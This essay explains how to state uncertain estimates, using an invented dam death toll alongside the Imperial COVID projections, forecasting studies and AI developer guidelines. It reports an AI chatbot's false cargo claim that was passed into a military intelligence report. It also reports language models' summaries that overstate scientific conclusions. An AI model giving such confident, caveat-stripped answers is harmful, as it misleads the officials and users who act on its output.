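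An adviser can avoid the confusion by giving the conditional figure and then the probability that its condition will hold. In the dam example, 3,000 is the estimated number of deaths if the dam fails. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 a year, another year without a failure doesn't count against that estimate.

### Imperial College's COVID-19 report

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They estimated that the epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour, a scenario they called "unlikely".

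The estimate assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9% of those infected would die. It left out the extra deaths that would occur if hospitals were overwhelmed, so it could have been too low even if nobody had acted to slow the epidemic. When the researchers varied the number of people each person would at first infect from 2.0 to 2.6, the estimated British toll ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. That is much narrower than a 90% range would have been, because it reflects uncertainty about only one input. The fatality rate, which came mainly from early Chinese data, was also uncertain.

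The report also estimated that isolating the sick and shielding the old would roughly halve the number of deaths. Much stricter measures, switched on and off over two years, would reduce the British toll to between about 6,000 and 120,000.

On 25 March, two days after Britain's lockdown began, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. The next day Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, said the researchers had "adjusted that number in the UK to 20,000" from half a million, and cited this as a reason to doubt alarming models. Ferguson replied publicly that he had not revised his assessment. The half-million figure was for a country that did nothing, and the 20,000 figure was for a country in lockdown. Without those conditions, the second figure looked like a correction to a mistaken forecast.

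The estimate of 20,000 deaths was far too low. Deaths in British hospitals alone passed it within a month. The estimate of 510,000 was never tested, because no country let the virus spread while its people carried on as normal.

People can repeat an estimate with its condition and still use it unfairly. On 29 March, President Trump said that 2.2 million Americans might have died if the country had done nothing, and that holding the toll to between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean "a very good job". The comparison made almost any policy look successful. People would have avoided crowds without being told to, so the toll without government action would probably have been lower than 2.2 million.

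The recorded American death toll neither confirms nor refutes Imperial's projection, though people have used it for both purposes, partly because the two cover different periods. Imperial's unmitigated epidemic would have peaked after about three months and been largely over by the autumn. Recorded American deaths passed one million in May 2022, after two years of new variants, restrictions and eventually vaccines.

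### A chatbot's guess in an intelligence report

The people who repeated these three estimates at least named their source. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI's conclusion circulated in the US military without any sign of where it had come from. It appeared in an intelligence report stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

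Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and it got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst then wrote up the chatbot's answer in the format that intelligence reports normally follow. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

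The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. An analyst reading a chatbot's reply on a screen knows where it came from, but once the claim was in the usual format, commanders apparently took it for conventional intelligence. They had no reason to discount it, because they couldn't see from the report how the analyst had reached the conclusion. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching them.

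News coverage of the incident left out part of the story in the same way. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that a chatbot misidentified the cargo, but the page's one-line summary for search engines says that "an analyst" did.

A number can lose its origin as easily as the claim about the ship's cargo did. If the official's staff paste the model's estimate of 3,000 deaths into the ministry's risk assessment template, the minister may assume that engineers simulated the flood. A neighbouring region might then quote the ministry's figure, and an AI model searching for evidence might mistake that quotation for independent support for its own estimate. Stating the range would not prevent this, because a range doesn't show where it came from.

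### Keeping the caveats attached

People who repeat an estimate usually copy a sentence or part of one, so they can easily leave out a condition stated in the next paragraph. The adviser can put the condition, the range and the source in the same sentence as the figure, with the condition first.

| Shortened version | Version that keeps its caveats |
|---|---|
| The war killed 100,000 Iraqi civilians | Outside Falluja, about 98,000 more people died than at the pre-war death rate (95% range 8,000 to 194,000), a household survey found |
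| Ebola cases could reach 1.4 million | If nothing slowed its spread, Ebola could infect 1.4 million people in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January, the CDC estimates |
| COVID-19 will kill 510,000 people | If neither the government nor the public reacted, COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain, according to one model |
| The dam could kill 3,000 people | If the dam failed, it would probably kill between 300 and 30,000 people, according to an AI estimate that no engineer has checked |

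The sentences on the right are longer, and a headline writer would still shorten them. But the writer would have to choose to remove "if the dam failed" from the start of a sentence, whereas they could leave out a footnote without thinking about it.

The nearest direct test was a study of health news by Adams and colleagues (2019), *Claims of causality in health news*, which covered 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They randomly selected some releases to include an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. About 20% of news stories repeated the statement when the release contained one, compared with almost none when it didn't. The difference between the randomly assigned groups was much smaller (15% against 10%), partly because press offices did not always follow their instructions, and it could be due to chance. Releases with caveats received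 about as much coverage as the others, so the caveats did not seem to put journalists off.

AI models also drop caveats when they summarise. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared nearly 5,000 summaries by ten models, all since superseded, with the original texts and with human summaries. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. An official who has an AI summarise a long briefing on the dam should check that the summary keeps the range and the words "if the dam failed".

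Neither study tested numerical ranges, and even in the more favourable comparison about four in five stories left out the caveat. The adviser should assume that most people will repeat only a few words, and include the uncertainty in those words. "Between 300 and 30,000 deaths" is nearly as short as "about 3,000 deaths", and someone who hears nothing else will still know how uncertain the estimate is.

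## Whether to give a number at all

An adviser can give a figure, answer without one, or decline to answer. An adviser who expects people to repeat "3,000 deaths" without its range might prefer to give no figure. Some researchers argue for giving the number with its range anyway, because readers given vague wording supply their own numbers. Others argue that when nobody knows enough to choose between rival models, even a range with a probability attached implies too much knowledge.

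### The case for numbers

In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote in their report that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts this episode and notes that the report's author later believed the vague wording had enabled the blunder.

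Foreign policy analysts often defend such wording by saying that world politics is too complex for finer distinctions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested that claim on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. To mimic vague wording, they rounded each percentage to the middle of a broader category, then recalculated the Brier score. With three categories, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 83%. If the event happens, the score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.028.

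The table gives the average increase in the Brier score. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven phrases of the 2015 US intelligence standard | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Three levels (low, moderate, high) | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Two levels (likely or not) | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |

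The percentage increases in the superforecasters' errors are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. On the median question, rounding their forecasts to three levels raised their error score by 55%.

Using the seven phrases barely reduced most forecasters' accuracy, so these results are a weak argument against a carefully defined vocabulary. But the calculation assumes that every reader translates each phrase into the right number, which real readers don't do. A small average loss can also hide a large one in a particular case. On the 2015 scale, "very unlikely" covers probabilities from 5% to 20%, so it would include the dam model's 19.5% chance of more than 10,000 deaths. An official who took the phrase to mean its midpoint, 12.5%, would turn down the standing agreement even if they would pay for it at any chance above 15%.

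#### How decision-makers react to precise odds

Critics also worry that numerical odds look more scientific than they are and could push leaders into rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security officials and online volunteers hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, while others read that the chance was 65%.

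Numerical odds did not make people more willing to act. Among 1,458 online volunteers, support for acting was 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale when the odds were numerical. Among the 208 officials in the main sample, there was no significant overall difference. In a second group of 199 officials, who saw only one version of the hostage case, support for acting was 4.52 with numerical odds and 5.33 without them, while support for waiting for more information was 4.11 with them and 3.14 without.

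The numbers may have made people think harder. A reader can multiply a 65% chance that the hostages are there by an 80% chance of getting them out alive, and see that the rescue has only a 52% chance of working. They can't do that calculation with "likely" and "very likely". But readers of the numerical version may instead have been more cautious simply because they saw a higher risk. That version put the risk to civilians at 35% where the verbal version said "unlikely", which people typically read as about 16%, according to a review that the same paper uses elsewhere.

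Numbers did cause trouble for people who had to produce them. In a second experiment, participants judged 35 statements about world affairs. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The gap was smaller under other ways of scoring the phrases and was not significant among the more accurate half of participants.

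People are overconfident whether they use words or numbers. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true less than 60% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. This is some of the best evidence for saying "I don't know". However, when officials spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence, the average Brier score improved from 0.291 to 0.274, so the remedy may be to give less extreme numbers instead of none.

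### When one distribution claims too much

The model's 90% range comes from a single lognormal distribution that somebody chose. Researchers speak of deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on which model is right or how likely each outcome is. Under those conditions, "a 19.5% chance of more than 10,000 deaths" may reflect the choice of curve more than what is known about floods.

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2018) criticises exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicted in 2017 that a health bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office warned that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests that the office publish a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Other economists have told him that this won't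 work, because clients and politicians want one number.

So far the advice is still to give a number with its range. The disagreement starts when percentiles can't be estimated from the data.

#### Bounds

Manski's own method asks what the data show before anyone adds doubtful assumptions. Suppose researchers studying a past dam failure traced 80% of the people in the flood's path and found that 5% of those had died. They know nothing about the other 20%. At one extreme all of the missing people survived, and at the other all of them died:

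lowest death rate = 0.80 × 5% = 4%

highest death rate = 4% + 20% = 24%

If the same rates applied to the 60,000 people below the invented dam, the toll would be between 2,400 and 14,400. The usual shortcut is to assume that the missing people died at the same rate as the others, which gives exactly 3,000. That is hard to believe, since the dead are harder to trace. The weaker assumption that the missing died at least as often as the others gives 3,000 to 14,400.

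Unlike a 90% range, these bounds carry no probabilities, so an official can't treat the middle as more likely than the ends. They also don't shrink if the researchers study a larger sample with the same share missing. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) calls the law of decreasing credibility.

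An official can combine bounds from different sources by keeping only their overlap. In Manski's example, three clinicians' records give bounds of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100% on a treatment's survival rate. If the rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. An official shouldn't do this with 90% ranges from different AI models, because any of those ranges may not contain the true value. Even if two models' errors were independent, both ranges would contain the true value only 81% of the time, and the overlap could be much too narrow.

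Bounds that avoid doubtful assumptions may be too wide to be useful. The range of 2,400 to 14,400 still depends on the next flood resembling the last. Without that assumption, we can say only that the toll will be between zero and 60,000.

#### Choosing without probabilities

Manski recommends making the decision by minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Climate scientists face a similar problem, because several dozen groups build models and there is no agreed way to pick the best one. Manski and two colleagues have applied the rule to climate policy, treating each credible model as possibly correct instead of averaging them.

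Suppose the official's agreement with neighbouring regions lasts 20 years, during which the dam has a 1 in 500 chance of failing. In a severe flood, with more than 10,000 deaths, the agreement would save 2,000 people who would otherwise die for lack of care. In a milder flood it would save nobody. If the flood is the severe kind, the agreement therefore saves an expected four lives. Its cost, in money diverted from other safety work, is equivalent to one life. The regrets, in lives, are:

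| | If a failure would be mild | If a failure would be severe |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Don't pay | 0 | 3 |

The largest regret is 1 for paying and 3 for not paying, so minimax regret favours paying. An official who used the model's distribution would not pay, because a 19.5% chance of a severe flood makes the agreement worth 0.78 lives, which is less than it costs.

Robust decision making, a method developed largely at the RAND Corporation, also avoids starting from one distribution. Analysts run each option through thousands of scenarios, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then look for an option that does acceptably in most scenarios. For the dam, they might find that the agreement matters only if the failure happens at night with almost no warning. The official might then prefer sirens, which help in nearly every scenario. This can be more useful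 than a better estimate of the toll, because it can reveal an option that nobody had considered.

A third approach is to give a set of probabilities instead of a single one, which theorists call imprecise probabilities. Suppose the adviser can defend any median from 1,500 to 6,000 deaths, with the same σ of 1.40. The chance of more than 10,000 deaths is then anywhere from 9% to 36%. Leaders sometimes receive something similar without asking for it. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later described it as "a 55-45 situation".

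#### The reply that every choice implies a weighting

Paying makes sense only if the official gives the severe flood at least a 25% chance, since a quarter of four lives is one. An official who won't state a probability must still pay or refuse, and so acts as if the chance were either at least 25% or below it.

Minimax regret has a weighting built in too. When there are two options and two cases, and each option is best in one case, it always picks the same option as treating the cases as equally likely. In the dam example, it gives the severe flood an implicit probability of 50%, well above any in the adviser's set. Robust decision making has a similar problem if analysts count the scenarios in which an option succeeds, because the count depends on how many scenarios of each kind they wrote.

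This reply is strong, but its supporters sometimes overstate what it proves. The choice shows only which side of 25% the official is on, not that a single number such as 19.5% describes what anyone knows. For a single decision, an adviser can average the probabilities in the set. Giving equal weight to medians of 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 yields about 21%, close to the model's original figure. But the average hides that reasonable people could differ by a factor of four, which matters to an official who could order a study first.

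### Declining to answer

An AI model could also respond that it has no sound basis for an estimate. Developers have reason to want this, since a model that answers only when it can offer something useful should give better advice on average, but users may stop listening to it.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. An AI advised roughly half of the participants on every decision. The others learned that it would give advice only when this was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions they saw the message "No advice available." Everyone received sound advice on the last two decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

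| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves most expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident users was not significant on its own. For the self-rated experts, withholding some advice seems to have prevented a fall in acceptance. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, and rose slightly when it sometimes gave no advice.

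Wolczynski and colleagues think experts tire of weighing one recommendation after another. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to advise, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance, leaving most of it unexplained. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of abstaining. Where the AI declined to advise one group, the other group was told to consider a different option, even if their first choice was already good. An adviser that only stopped making pointless suggestions might have done as well.

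The AI declined at random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model declines because it can't give a reliable answer. The experiment also involved a series of choices, so any effect on whether people accept later advice doesn't apply to an official who asks about a dam only once.

If an AI declines to give an estimate, the main harm to that official is having to decide without it. In the cracked dam example, evacuation was worthwhile if a failure would kill more than 200 people. Without the model's estimate, an official who guessed 100 deaths would leave people in their homes, even though the model's whole 90% range was above 200. The official would not learn that evacuation was worthwhile, which was the only conclusion the model could support with confidence.

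Giving no number is better when the model knows no more than the official does and the official would trust its estimate anyway, as people did when an AI confidently answered obscure questions about films. It's also better when the question has a false premise or the model can't tell which dam the official means. In many other cases, the model can answer part of the question. Without estimating the death toll, it could say how many people live in the flood's path, what share of people died in comparable floods, and which engineering study would settle the rest.

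### What developers and governments ask of advisers

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge what it doesn't know and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. The constitution discourages deliberate vagueness but allows Claude to openly decline to answer. Claude therefore shouldn't say "deaths could be significant" if it has a more definite view. The constitution doesn't specify whether Claude should express that view as one distribution or several.

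The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say models should express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. They also rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking suits questions with a right answer. For the dam, 3,000 will almost certainly be wrong as an exact figure, so a strict reading would rank it below no answer. A range of 300 to 30,000 can be right and useful even if nobody knows the toll. A better ranking for estimates would score the range, as the interval score does.

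Official standards for human analysts are more specific about format. US Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out a seven-step scale of likelihood and separates likelihood from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence.

Analysts don't always keep likelihood and confidence apart. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point to the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment included the likelihood scale, but its key judgements used none of the scale's terms. Two agencies had "high confidence" that Russia's president had wanted to help Donald Trump win and a third had "moderate confidence", which left readers to guess how likely each agency thought it was. Some agencies go further and discourage numbers. In a 2015 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that it did not condone percentages for likelihood.

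The British Treasury's *Aqua Book*, a guide to sound analysis in government, makes analysts responsible for managing uncertainty and explaining it to the people who commission their work. British defence intelligence has its own scale of probability words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood the official British and American scales less well than scales based on evidence about how readers interpret the words.

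The American practice of separating likelihood from confidence would suit an AI model well. The model could give a 20% chance of more than 10,000 deaths and add that its confidence in that figure is low because no engineer has studied the valley. The developers' principles allow this but don't require it.

### The dam under each approach

The approaches agree about the evacuation, provided the adviser says something. They disagree about the standing agreement:

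| Approach | Evacuate for a week? | Pay for the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution, median 3,000 | Yes | No, it is worth 0.78 lives and costs 1 |
| A set of distributions, medians 1,500 to 6,000 | Yes, under every one | No verdict, it is worth 0.35 to 1.4 lives |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes |
| No answer, so the official relies on a guess of 100 | No | No |

Whether to use one distribution or several makes no practical difference when every plausible toll is on the same side of the decision threshold. It matters when the threshold falls among the plausible values, as it does for the agreement. Even then, much of the dispute is about who should make the final judgement. If the adviser gives a single distribution, the adviser's choice of curve determines the decision. If the adviser gives a set of distributions, the choice returns to the official, who may know less about floods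 but is answerable for the result. Under minimax regret, a rule about caution determines the decision, and adopting that rule is a value judgement that the official, not the AI, should make.

The adviser can give both a single estimate and a range: "About a 20% chance of more than 10,000 deaths, though other reasonable assumptions give anything from 9% to 36%." From this, the official can see that the decision on the agreement is close.
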